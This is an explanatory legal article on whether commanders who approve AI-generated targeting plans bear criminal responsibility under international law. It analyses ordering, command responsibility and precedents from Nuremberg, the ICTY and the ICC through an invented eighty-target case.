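# Does approving machine-generated plans make a commander responsible under international law?

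## What a commander approves, and the two legal routes to guilt

International criminal law can hold a military commander guilty of a war crime that other people carried out. A commander who instructs others to do what amounts to a crime is liable for ordering it. A commander who fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates is liable under command responsibility, which lawyers also call superior responsibility. Courts developed both rules in cases where human officers gave instructions or ignored crimes, and human soldiers did the killing.

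Armed forces now use software to draft strike plans and target lists, which a commander then approves, sometimes within seconds. If such a plan leads to the bombing of a hospital, the commander's guilt depends on how the law classifies the approval and on what the commander knew at the time. Lawyers disagree about both. Some treat approving a plan as ordering it. Others look to command responsibility, but they disagree over whether it requires a human subordinate or whether the AI system can count as a subordinate. Others conclude that trusting the machine can mean no one is guilty. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided the question for an AI-generated plan, so all of these positions are arguments from older cases.

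### How a plan reaches the commander

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and with what. Procedures vary between countries, but the American one is public and detailed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for operations that combine several services, divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staffs develop targets and then match weapons to them, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the damage. The phases overlap in practice, and a faster procedure covers targets that turn up during the current day's operations.

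In the second phase, staff usually have a chance to catch mistakes about what a building is. An analyst nominates the building and opens an electronic folder for intelligence and legal information about it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the building goes on a list of candidate targets. Intelligence agencies can then vet it by checking that it is what the analyst thinks it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies. Next, a validation board considers whether the target fits the commander's guidance and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also continuously update a separate no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places.

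In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The Joint Chiefs do not allow the estimate to settle the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

The draft list then goes to the commander, who can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. After approval, staff issue tasking orders to the units that will attack. Approval and order are formally separate steps, but the orders result from the approval and would not go out without it. The commander may also delegate the power to approve, so the officer whose guilt is at issue need not be the most senior one.

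The commander sees little of the detail behind a plan. Staff condense each folder into a brief and normally present the commander with a summary of the whole plan. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018), a set of slides on military law, includes sample target cards. One card describes a barracks and lists an Mk-82 bomb, a collateral damage score of 2 out of 5, the desired effect ("neutralize"), and imagery as the supporting intelligence. The card is a teaching example rather than an operational file, but a commander reading one like it would have only the word "barracks" to distinguish the target from a clinic.

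Under the doctrine, a commander is supposed to rely on the staff's work, and nobody assumes that a general re-examines the satellite pictures. After approval, unit planners should confirm that each target still matters and that its location is accurate, and the attacking force should identify the target before engaging it.

### What decision-support systems add

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or plans to people who formally make the decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three things such software can do. It can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy movements, or recommend an action. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote, while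 current ones use machine learning, including large language models, to combine many kinds of data.

Software of this kind can now be used at almost any stage of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting overall objectives is still mostly aspirational, though AI wargames may shape those objectives indirectly. In target development, a system can flag people whose daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters and rank them. It can help choose the munition and estimate the harm to civilians. During the mission, it can track the target and report which weapons are available, and afterwards it can help assess the damage.

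*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how these pieces work together. In the example, analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its collateral damage estimate. The commander, with a military lawyer, weighs the target's possible escape against the added danger to civilians.

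People make every choice in that story, but they choose from options the software has drawn up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes a shift from AI inside individual weapons to AI that helps plan and command whole operations. A commander may therefore face a complete course of action instead of a single proposed target, and a complete plan is harder to question or change piece by piece. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that even in an ordinary target list, removing one seemingly isolated target can make the entire list ineffective.

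Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain AI (some classifications include landmines), and it operates only in the phase when forces carry out the attack. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it strikes the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

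The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether an attack is lawful before activating the weapon, and circumstances may change afterwards. A commander using a decision-support system makes that judgement after the system has produced its output, and bases it partly on that output. This is attractive to a prosecutor because there is always a human decision between the software's output and the attack.

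How much the human decides can vary. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, where the system engages the target by itself. A decision-support system can come to work like the automatic mode without anyone changing a setting. Speed leaves people less time to examine its output, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite available contrary information, makes them less inclined to. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the operator may end up passively approving recommendations, at which point the system is in effect an autonomous weapon. Rubber-stamp approval is approval by someone who has the authority to refuse but does not examine what they are approving.

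The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 so far covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this omission to a presumption, which they consider flawed, that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact.

### The eighty-target plan

The views and legal tests are easier to compare on one set of facts. The following case is invented.

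A decision-support system drafts a plan with 80 targets overnight. In the morning the commander approves it in 40 minutes, or 30 seconds for each target. Target 47 is a clinic with no military use, which an old record lists as a barracks. An aircrew who believe the list bomb it. The case has three versions:

- In version A, nobody has warned the commander of errors.
- In version B, a test report on the commander's desk gives the system's error rate: one target in ten is wrong.
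- In version C, a staff officer knew that target 47 was a clinic and sent it forward anyway.

At Version B's error rate of one in ten, a list of 80 should contain about eight mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a list with none is 0.9 to the power of 80, or roughly 1 in 4,600. This matters for any test of knowledge, because the commander can be practically certain that something on the list is wrong, while the same report supports only a one-in-ten doubt about target 47 in particular.

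### When a breach becomes a crime

Putting a building on a target list does not make it lawful to attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* makes this point expressly, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, do most of the work:

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting.
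- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to take constant care to spare civilians.

The bombing of target 47 looks like a failure of distinction. If a feasible check would have revealed that the record was old, it was also a failure of precautions. These failures alone do not establish that anyone committed a war crime.

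One reason is that only serious violations are war crimes. In its *Definition of War Crimes*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds that states treat a violation as serious if it endangers protected people or objects, or breaches important values. In the *Tadić* case in 1995, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal gave the example of a soldier who takes a loaf of bread from a private person in occupied territory. The soldier breaks the Hague Regulations but does not commit a war crime. Bombing a clinic easily passes the test of seriousness. It would probably pass even if the bomb missed, since the drafters of the International Criminal Court's definitions decided that launching an attack on civilians or civilian objects can be enough.

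The required state of mind is harder to establish. War crimes are violations committed wilfully, which the ICRC takes to mean intentionally or recklessly, though the exact standard varies by crime. Recklessness here means being aware of a risk of unlawful harm and accepting it, so carelessness alone is not enough.

The gap between rule and crime is clearest for proportionality. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on the harm the attacker should expect, while the crime requires launching the attack knowing that the harm will be *clearly* excessive. The gap is wider for precautions, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, contains no separate crime of failing to take them.

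The closest offences for target 47 are directing an attack against a medical unit or against a civilian object. A commander who sincerely believes the clinic is a barracks can plead mistake of fact, a false belief that removes the intent or knowledge a crime requires. So even if the commander checked far too little and the state broke the law of war, the commander may not be guilty of these offences.

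### Liability for what the commander does

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, *Individual criminal responsibility*, applies to anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. It also applies to anyone who "orders, solicits or induces" a crime that occurs or is attempted. Article 7(1) of the statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) similarly covered anyone who planned, instigated, ordered, committed or aided a crime.

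The tribunal's judges explained ordering in their 2001 judgment against Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez. According to the ICTY chapter *Individual Criminal Responsibility*, the accused must have had the authority to order, but a formal superior–subordinate relationship is unnecessary. The order can take any form and pass through intermediaries, and a prosecutor can prove it from the circumstances. The commander's state of mind matters, not that of the subordinate who carries out the order, so the innocence of the aircrew over target 47 would not by itself protect the commander. But the judges also required that the accused directly or indirectly intended the crime. A commander who approves a strike list plainly has authority over what follows, but it is much harder to infer an intent to attack a clinic from a 30-second look at a card that describes a barracks.

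### Liability for what the commander fails to do

Command responsibility took shape in the trials after the Second World War. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not mention it. Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements them, included it in *Article 86* (1977), titled "Failure to act". Article 87 sets out the underlying duty of commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

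Command responsibility requires an underlying crime by a subordinate. The doctrine has three elements: a superior-subordinate relationship, the required knowledge on the superior's part, and the superior's failure to act. On the relationship, the ICRC's legal factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* stresses real power over formal rank. The tribunals' test was effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The main texts word the elements differently from one another.

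| Text | Relationship | Knowledge | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Superior and subordinate | Knew, or had information that should have led to the conclusion, that the subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach | Did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it |
| ICTY statute, Article 7(3) | Superior and subordinate | Knew or had reason to know that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so | Did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish those responsible |
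| Rome Statute, Article 28, for military commanders | Forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and control | Knew, or in the circumstances should have known, of crimes that the forces were committing or were about to commit | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution |

Some of these differences could decide a case. "Had reason to know" means that the superior held information that called for further inquiry. "Should have known" may also cover a commander who held no such information because he or she never looked. How much the two tests really differ depends on the case law on knowledge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, also requires that the crimes be "a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The earlier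 tribunals, as the ICRC notes, required no direct causal link. The Rome Statute is more lenient toward civilian superiors, who are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

A position of authority is never enough to make a commander guilty. The judges in the Kordić case said that command responsibility is not strict liability, which means liability without fault. A commander convicted under command responsibility is not held responsible as if he or she had personally committed the subordinates' crimes, but the gravity of those crimes affects how serious the commander's own responsibility is.

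Command responsibility is an awkward fit for approval. It punishes an omission, which is why the ICTY judges called it "indirect", whereas liability for ordering punishes an act. Signing off a strike plan is an act, and the same judges thought direct liability was the better way to deal with a superior who knew of the crimes and used his powers to plan or assist them. A prosecutor who prefers command responsibility has to redescribe the approval as an omission, such as not checking the list or not striking out target 47. But the offence is failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, and not checking a document is at most evidence of that. It would also be odd to accuse the commander of failing to prevent the bombing of the clinic when the aircrew bombed it because the commander's approval released their orders.

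In versions A and B, it is hard to identify a subordinate who committed a crime. The aircrew believed the list, and it is disputed whether software could ever count as a subordinate. In version C, the staff officer who knew about the clinic is a candidate. The charge there is more familiar: a superior did not stop what a subordinate was doing. The signature is mainly evidence of what the commander had the power to stop and the chance to notice. Apart from the approval, if the commander learns after the strike what the officer knew and neither punishes the officer nor reports the matter, that failure can be a basis for guilt, however carefully the commander read the plan.

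## The view that approving a plan is the same as ordering it

Until someone with authority approves a strike plan, it is only a proposal and units do not act on it. The commander who approves the plan is therefore its author in law, whoever or whatever drafted it. That commander has ordered the attack on target 47 as fully as if he or she had chosen the building from a map.

This view needs no new rule for AI, because commanders have always approved orders that other people wrote. In the High Command case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried senior German officers. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces the judges' account of how staff officers turned general directives into properly prepared orders and submitted them to their superiors for approval. Even a chief of staff had no command authority. An order he signed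 in his own name did not bind the units below, so he signed "for" or "by order of" his commander. Software that drafts a plan has no command authority either. If a staff officer's draft becomes the commander's order on approval, it is hard to see why a machine's draft should not.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He regards an AI system as an instrument, so a person who deliberately uses one to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, much like someone who pulls a trigger. His military examples involve autonomous weapons and corrupted targeting data rather than the approval of strike plans, but the same reasoning would prevent a commander from claiming that the software was the real decision-maker.

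A defence lawyer might reply that approving a plan is weaker than instructing someone to carry it out, since a commander who signs a list may only be allowing a process to continue. This argument would be stronger if the process could continue without the signature. Whether it succeeds depends on what courts require for an act to count as ordering.

### What ordering requires

Judges of the International Criminal Court, or ICC, set out the elements in 2012, when they issued an arrest warrant for Sylvestre Mudacumura, the top military commander of an armed group in eastern Congo. Under Article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute, they required that:

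- the accused is in a position of authority;
- the accused instructs another person, in any form, either to commit a crime that then occurs or is attempted, or to do something in the execution of which a crime is carried out;
- the order has a direct effect on the crime or the attempt;
- the accused knows, at a minimum, that carrying out the order will lead to the crime in the ordinary course of events.

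The order need not name a particular crime. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Mudacumura's troops had received a general order to create a humanitarian catastrophe, and that they committed war crimes while carrying it out.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's cases largely match this view, except on awareness. The Case Matrix Network's collection of judgment extracts includes the trial judges' summary in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. According to that summary, the authority behind an order may be temporary, as long as it would compel another person to obey. The prosecutor must prove that the order had a direct and substantial effect on the crime, but not that the crime would never have happened without it.

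Approving a strike plan seems to meet these requirements on authority, instruction and effect. The commander has formal authority, the aircrew receive the instruction through the tasking orders, and the attack would not have happened without the approval. The order is also linked more directly to the result than in many of the older cases, where prosecutors often had to connect a commander's lawful-sounding order with excesses that troops committed while carrying it out. The aircrew who bombed target 47 followed the plan exactly.

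The aircrew's innocence raises a difficulty at the ICC, where judges class ordering as accessorial, meaning that the accused is liable for a part in someone else's crime. If the aircrew honestly believed they were bombing a barracks, it is not obvious whose crime the commander took part in. A prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging the commander with committing the crime through another person, which Article 25(3)(a) allows whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. Coco notes that the German scholar Kai Ambos thinks ordering is better understood as a form of committing a crime through another person. Coco doubts that anyone can commit a crime this way through an AI system, because it is not a person, but that doubt does not apply to the aircrew. The prosecutor would still have to prove the commander's own state of mind, and courts disagree about what state of mind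 is enough.

### How likely the crime must seem

The leading case on the lower standard is that of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. ICTY trial judges convicted him of ordering crimes by his forces and of failing to prevent or punish them, and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. They thought it enough that a person giving an order knows of a risk of crimes and accepts it.

In 2004 the ICTY appeals judges rejected this test. The trial judges had not specified how great the risk must be, and violations are always possible in war, so the test would have made any commander who issued an order criminally responsible.

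To find a better test, the appeals judges looked at national law. The American Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. Britain's House of Lords also required that taking the risk be unreasonable in the circumstances the accused knew of. Australia's High Court held that a person who kills without intending to is guilty of murder if he knew that death or grievous injury was probable, but not if he knew only that it was possible. French, Italian and German law can require only that the accused foresaw the harm as possible and came to terms with it.

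The appeals judges adopted a standard closer to the common-law approach. A person is liable for ordering a crime if they order an act with "the awareness of the substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed" in carrying it out. Ordering with that awareness counts as accepting the crime, so a prosecutor need not prove acceptance separately.

The difference mattered in Blaškić's case. For the villages of Lončari and Očehnići, the trial judges had found only that he intentionally took the risk of crimes when he sent in his troops, and the ICTY appeals judges reviewed that finding under the stricter test. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*, they acquitted him of numerous charges in all, including those over crimes in the Ahmići area.

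The appeals judges did not quantify a "substantial likelihood", but a later trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik suggests that the threshold is high. The accused, a Yugoslav army commander, had ordered an attack on Srđ, a hill above the city, knowing that his forces had shelled Dubrovnik before. They did so again, deliberately and indiscriminately. In the passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the trial judges accepted that he knew of a "real and obvious" risk, rather than a slight or remote one, but found that the evidence did not establish a substantial likelihood.

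The ICC has not adopted even this standard. The 2012 decision requires awareness that the crime *will* be committed, which is close to certainty. The judges drew on the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals for much of their analysis of ordering, but their wording on awareness matches the Rome Statute's general rule on intent. Coco likewise finds that the court has generally demanded a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome. The 2012 decision concerned only an arrest warrant, and trial judges could read the statute differently. Trial judges did rely on ordering in October 2025, when they convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, who has appealed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* (2025) describes his liability as resting partly on specific orders that contributed substantially to the crimes. Because he told his fighters to commit crimes, his case is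 a poor guide to the guilt of a commander who signed a list without reading it.

### Orders the commander never saw

The High Command case is more relevant, because the officers disputed who was responsible for paperwork. Fourteen men were charged with war crimes that included drafting and distributing unlawful orders, and one killed himself during the trial. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records that the tribunal convicted eleven of the others on these charges and acquitted two. Generals testified that they left some functions to their chiefs of staff and did not always know what went out under their authority. Staff officers answered that the commander alone was responsible for whatever was done in his name.

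The judges accepted neither position in full. They found that most orders carried only the chief of staff's signature and that the commander often never saw them. Subordinates still had to obey these orders, so the judges presumed that the orders represented the commander's will "unless repudiated by him".

This is the best precedent for the view that approving a plan is the same as ordering it. If an order that the general never read is presumed to be his, then a plan that a commander approved after a glance must be his as well, since signing it would hardly reduce his responsibility.

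But the presumption concerns whose order it is, which is only part of the question of guilt. The judges stated it while explaining what a chief of staff is responsible for. Elsewhere in the judgment they refused to convict anyone on rank alone and required a personal dereliction. They also assumed that a commander would normally be told of orders issued on his behalf and could then repudiate them. Someone who approves 80 strikes in 40 minutes may have no chance to do so before the aircraft reach their targets.

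During the siege of Leningrad, German orders called for artillery fire to stop civilians from fleeing through the lines. The tribunal found that these orders were "known to and approved by" Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, the first-named defendant. The judges did not stop to consider whether approving was the same as ordering. They asked whether the orders were unlawful, decided that under the law of the time they were not, and cleared him on that charge. This is only slight support for treating the approver as responsible, since the acquittal meant the judges never had to settle the point. Von Leeb also knew what the orders were for, whereas the commander in the eighty-target plan does not know that target 47 is a clinic.

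### Orders passed down from above

The tribunal applied a more lenient rule to a field commander who passed on an order from his superiors. He was responsible only if the order was "criminal upon its face" or the prosecution showed that he knew it was criminal. The judges reasoned that a field commander could not be expected to draw fine legal distinctions. He could presume that someone had properly determined the order's legality before issuing it, unless he specifically knew otherwise.

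A commander accused over an AI-generated plan would want to invoke this rule. The card for target 47 reads "barracks", so nothing about it is criminal on its face. In the American procedure, a validation board has also already considered whether attacking each target would be lawful, so the commander could claim to have relied on its review.

The commander in the example has more power than an officer who relays an order. An officer who receives an order from above has a duty to obey, and the tribunal noted that a German commander had no legal power to countermand his superiors. The commander in the example can reject the software's plan or strike out a single entry, and so resembles the superior who issues an order more than the officer who relays it. A harmless-looking document gives that superior less protection. The trial judges in the Blaškić case thought it irrelevant whether an order's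 illegality was apparent on its face, because the commander's own state of mind is what counts. The transmission rule would fit better if a higher headquarters had already approved the list and sent it down for execution. The officer at that headquarters would then have given the order.

The tribunal held some officers responsible even though they had only passed an order on, an exception that could matter a great deal for unreliable software. The Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order removed civilians in occupied territory from the jurisdiction of courts-martial and left officers on the spot to deal with them. The judges held field commanders responsible for passing down, "without proper safeguards as to its application", an order that "could, and from its terms would, be illegally applied". They also observed that the order allowed commanders-in-chief of army groups to eliminate it from their areas,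 and that none had done so.

A prosecutor could argue that a commander who releases a plan from a system with a known error rate, with no check on its entries, is in a similar position, because he or she also had the power to prevent the harm and did not use it. This argument is weakest on the phrase about the order's terms. Anyone who read the Barbarossa order could see the danger in it, whereas the terms of a strike plan are lawful and the danger lies in facts the plan gets wrong. The commander would have to learn of that danger from another source, such as a test report.

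### Chiefs of staff who checked only the form

In the Hostages case, against Wilhelm List and other German officers, another Nuremberg tribunal tried two chiefs of staff, Foertsch and von Geitner, who had approved orders without being responsible for their substance. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reports that a chief of staff could not be held responsible for the results of his commander's orders when he had approved their form and issued them on the commander's behalf.

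The Hostages finding did not give chiefs of staff general immunity. The Commission pointed to two earlier trials in which courts had convicted chiefs of staff who, it explained, had taken a closer, more willing and more active part in the crimes. The High Command judges accepted the Hostages finding as sound but limited it to its facts, refusing to extend it into a rule that the commanding general alone is to blame. They held that a staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of an order commits a crime himself.

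A commander who rubber-stamps a plan behaves much like Foertsch and von Geitner. The commander checks that the plan is complete and correctly formatted, then signs it without considering whether each target is lawful. If guilt depended on how closely an officer had engaged with a plan's contents, the commander would have a good claim to be acquitted, as they were.

A commander who approves a machine-generated plan has authority that a chief of staff lacks. The orders that a chief of staff checked for form were already the commander's, and the chief of staff's approval was an administrative step before they were issued. A machine-generated plan is nobody's order until the commander approves it. The commander is therefore more like the general in the High Command case whose staff issued orders in his name. That general had also read little or nothing, but the orders were presumed to be his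 because they were issued on his authority.

A commander who approves machine-generated plans is in a more exposed position than the general who issued orders without reading them. The general's chief of staff had usually read the orders and could be convicted if he had knowingly turned a criminal idea into an order. When software drafts the plan, there may be no such person. This gives courts a reason to scrutinize the commander more closely, but it is not evidence of what he or she knew.

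### The eighty-target plan under this view

Based on these authorities, a court could readily find that the commander ordered the attack on target 47 in both version A and version B. The commander performed the same act of approval each time, but with different information.

In version A, nobody had warned the commander of errors, though he or she presumably knew that target lists sometimes contain mistakes. The Blaškić appeals judges held that awareness of this kind of background risk is insufficient, and it falls further short of the ICC's standard. So the commander gave the order but, on this evidence, is not guilty of ordering a crime. The speed of the approval does not help the prosecutor much. Spending thirty seconds per target may show that the commander was careless, but liability for ordering depends on awareness, and a person who barely looks at a list learns little from it.

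Version B is harder to decide. Assuming the commander had read the test report, the result depends on whether a court looks at target 47 alone, where the known chance of error was 10 per cent, or at the whole plan, where some error was practically certain. If a "real and obvious" risk fell short in the Dubrovnik case, a 10 per cent risk probably does too.

The tests seem to differ on which crimes count. The Blaškić judges referred to the likelihood that "a crime" will be committed in the execution of the order. If the order is the whole plan, any crime among the 80 strikes would seem to count. The ICC judges referred to awareness that "the crime" will be committed, which seems more likely to mean the particular attack on trial.

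Even for the plan as a whole, some wrong entries would not lead to unlawful strikes, because the target would be an empty field or a different military building. Suppose half of the errors are clinics, homes or other protected places, and that errors are independent. Each target then has a 5 per cent chance of being a protected place, and the chance that the list contains at least one is about 98 per cent. If only one error in ten is of this kind, the chance falls to about 55 per cent. The test report in the example gives no such breakdown, so a prosecutor would have to show what the commander understood about the kind of mistakes the system made. An honest mistake about a building is also not in itself a war crime, and the defence would argue that the commander could expect mistakes without expecting crimes.

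Judging by the whole plan could also expose careful commanders to conviction. A list of 1,000 targets drawn up by careful people, with an error rate of only 1 per cent, would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of containing no mistakes. If near-certainty of some error were enough, anyone who commanded a large air campaign would be at risk however good the checking had been, which is very close to the result the Blaškić appeals judges set out to avoid. The national laws they surveyed suggest a way to limit this, because under American and British law the risk must have been unjustifiable or unreasonable to take. A court could hold that it is unreasonable to release 80 strikes at a known error rate of one in ten after 30 seconds on each, but reasonable to release a list that people have checked as well as they can. The appeals judges did not include that condition in their test for ordering, so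 a prosecutor in version B would be asking a court to develop the law.

In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a new rule under which courts would presume that a commander who authorises a high-risk decision-support system was reckless, unless the commander can show due diligence in deploying it. In version B, the unread list and the test report would count heavily against the commander. The rule would be less useful for a charge of ordering at the ICC, because in 2012 the court's judges required awareness that the crime will happen, which is more than recklessness.

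## The view that command responsibility runs only through human subordinates

A prosecutor who cannot show that the commander knew enough to be guilty of ordering a crime may turn to command responsibility. Its knowledge tests are less strict, but it requires that someone under the commander committed a crime.

On the orthodox view, commanders bear command responsibility only for crimes committed by human subordinates. If an AI-generated plan leads to the bombing of a clinic, the doctrine applies only if an analyst, operator, staff officer, developer or other person under command committed a crime with the plan. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes this as the established position. He found no case law supporting the idea that the machine itself can be the subordinate.

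The law professor Alessandra Spadaro gives the fullest defence of the orthodox view in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). She writes about autonomous weapons, but her argument also applies to decision-support systems. With these systems, more people work on a target before the attack, so more people could be culpable, although each of them may know very little about the target.

### Why someone below the commander must have committed a crime

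The requirement comes from the wording of the statutes, which make commanders responsible for what their forces or subordinates did. Lawyers call this liability derivative. It resembles that of a loan guarantor, who owes nothing if the borrower owes nothing.

Spadaro cites a further reason from Guénaël Mettraux, who wrote a standard book on the doctrine. An international court can try only the crimes in its statute, and carelessly approving a target list is not one of them, so the court's jurisdiction over the commander also depends on a subordinate's crime.

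Command responsibility can arise from a subordinate ordering or assisting a crime, even if someone else dropped the bomb. This matters here because the person most likely to know the truth about target 47 works on the staff, far from the aircraft. The commander also need not have known who the subordinate was. Coco cites the ICTY appeals judgment on Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, for the point that a prosecutor must prove that the guilty subordinates existed, even if the commander could not have identified them.

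Developers are the least promising candidates for the human subordinate. Spadaro notes that a prosecutor would have to prove the developer's intent, and also that the law of war already applied when the developer did the work, that the work was connected to the armed conflict, and that it caused the crime. Developers often finish their work years before the war in which an army uses it. Many also work for private companies, and a field commander has little power to discipline a contractor's engineers.

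### Justifications and excuses

Spadaro argues that the underlying crime must be complete, meaning that the subordinate performed the prohibited act with the required state of mind and in the required context, such as an armed conflict. Her opponents think the prohibited act alone can be enough. They disagree about whether the commander is responsible when the subordinate has a defence.

Many legal systems divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justification makes the act lawful, as when a soldier kills an attacker in self-defence. An excuse leaves the act unlawful but means the person is not to blame, for example because of diminished mental capacity.

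Chantal Meloni, a scholar of international criminal law, holds that a subordinate's justification also protects the commander, since nothing unlawful happened, but that a subordinate's excuse does not. If a soldier with diminished mental capacity shoots prisoners, the commander should still have stopped the shooting and reported it to the authorities, who can decide whether the excuse is valid. The commander is free of blame only for not punishing the soldier, because the soldier was not punishable.

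Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, two international lawyers, argue that if a commander can be responsible when the subordinate is not culpable, then a crime in this context means a prohibited act, which a machine can perform. They add that a commander must intervene while a crime is still unfolding, before all its elements exist.

Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form intent, so a machine's lack of intent cannot be treated as an excuse. She accepts that the duty to prevent covers crimes that are about to happen, but only if the expected act would be a complete crime. A commander who sees soldiers lining up prisoners against a wall has to act before anyone fires because the soldiers are about to commit murder. An honest aircrew that takes off with the wrong address is not about to commit a comparable crime.

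Spadaro has the better argument, and it also matters for the humans who trusted the list. The aircrew who bombed target 47 made a mistake of fact, which is not an excuse in Meloni's sense. As Coco explains, such a mistake prevents the prosecutor from proving intent, so there is no crime to excuse. The Rome Statute recognises the mistake only if it negates the mental element, which leaves the crime incomplete, though a prosecutor might still group it with the excuses because the statute calls it a ground for excluding criminal responsibility. A court could therefore accept everything Meloni says and still find no underlying crime in the aircrew's conduct. To convict the commander, it would have to adopt the broader claim that a prohibited act is enough.

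### Liability for the crime or for the neglect

Lawyers also disagree about what a commander is guilty of under command responsibility. Some say the commander is liable for the subordinate's crime, while others say the commander is guilty only of a separate offence, dereliction of duty.

Spadaro cites a commentary by Roberta Arnold and Miles Jackson, who conclude that most scholars and judges consider commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The courts have not been entirely clear. ICC trial judges described the doctrine as a distinct form of liability when they convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader later acquitted on appeal. The ICTY does not treat a convicted commander as having personally committed the crimes, which fits either reading.

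The choice would change what a conviction means in version C. A commander held liable for the staff officer's crime would be linked to an attack on a clinic, while one convicted of neglect would be guilty of failing to control the staff. Critics of the prevailing reading think it blames people who failed to act for far more than they did, and a separate offence would partly answer that criticism.

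The choice matters even more when no subordinate is guilty. If the commander is liable for a subordinate's crime, the case fails because there is no such crime, but if the offence is the commander's own neglect, a prosecutor can at least argue that the subordinate's state of mind is irrelevant. Coco observes that Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the second reading, and considers it open to question.

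Treating neglect as a separate offence would not remove the need for an underlying crime. A law against failing to report a theft still requires a theft, and the treaties define the commander's neglect as a failure to prevent or punish crimes. To convict without an underlying crime, a court would have to redefine the offence as a failure to prevent unlawful harm.

An offence of that kind would be hard to distinguish from failing to take precautions in attack. Spadaro distinguishes the two duties because failing to take precautions can make a state responsible but is not in itself an international crime. If command responsibility no longer required a subordinate's crime, judges would be criminalising conduct that states had chosen to regulate without criminal penalties. Spadaro also thinks this would be unfair, because whoever was nominally in control would always be liable, on a standard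 close to negligence.

### The staff officer who knew about the clinic

On the orthodox view, version C makes command responsibility possible. The staff officer knew that target 47 was a clinic, so the prosecutor can try to prove that a human subordinate committed a complete crime.

The officer did not bomb anything, so the prosecutor would probably say that he or she committed the crime through the aircrew, who were unwitting tools. The officer's lawyer would point out that a validation board was supposed to review the target and that the commander could have struck it out. An officer who honestly expected the board or the commander to catch the error may not have intended the attack.

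Rubber-stamp approval by the commander could then make the officer's crime easier to prove, and without that crime the commander could not be liable. If everyone on the staff knew that the commander signed whatever the system produced, the officer could hardly claim to have relied on the commander's review.

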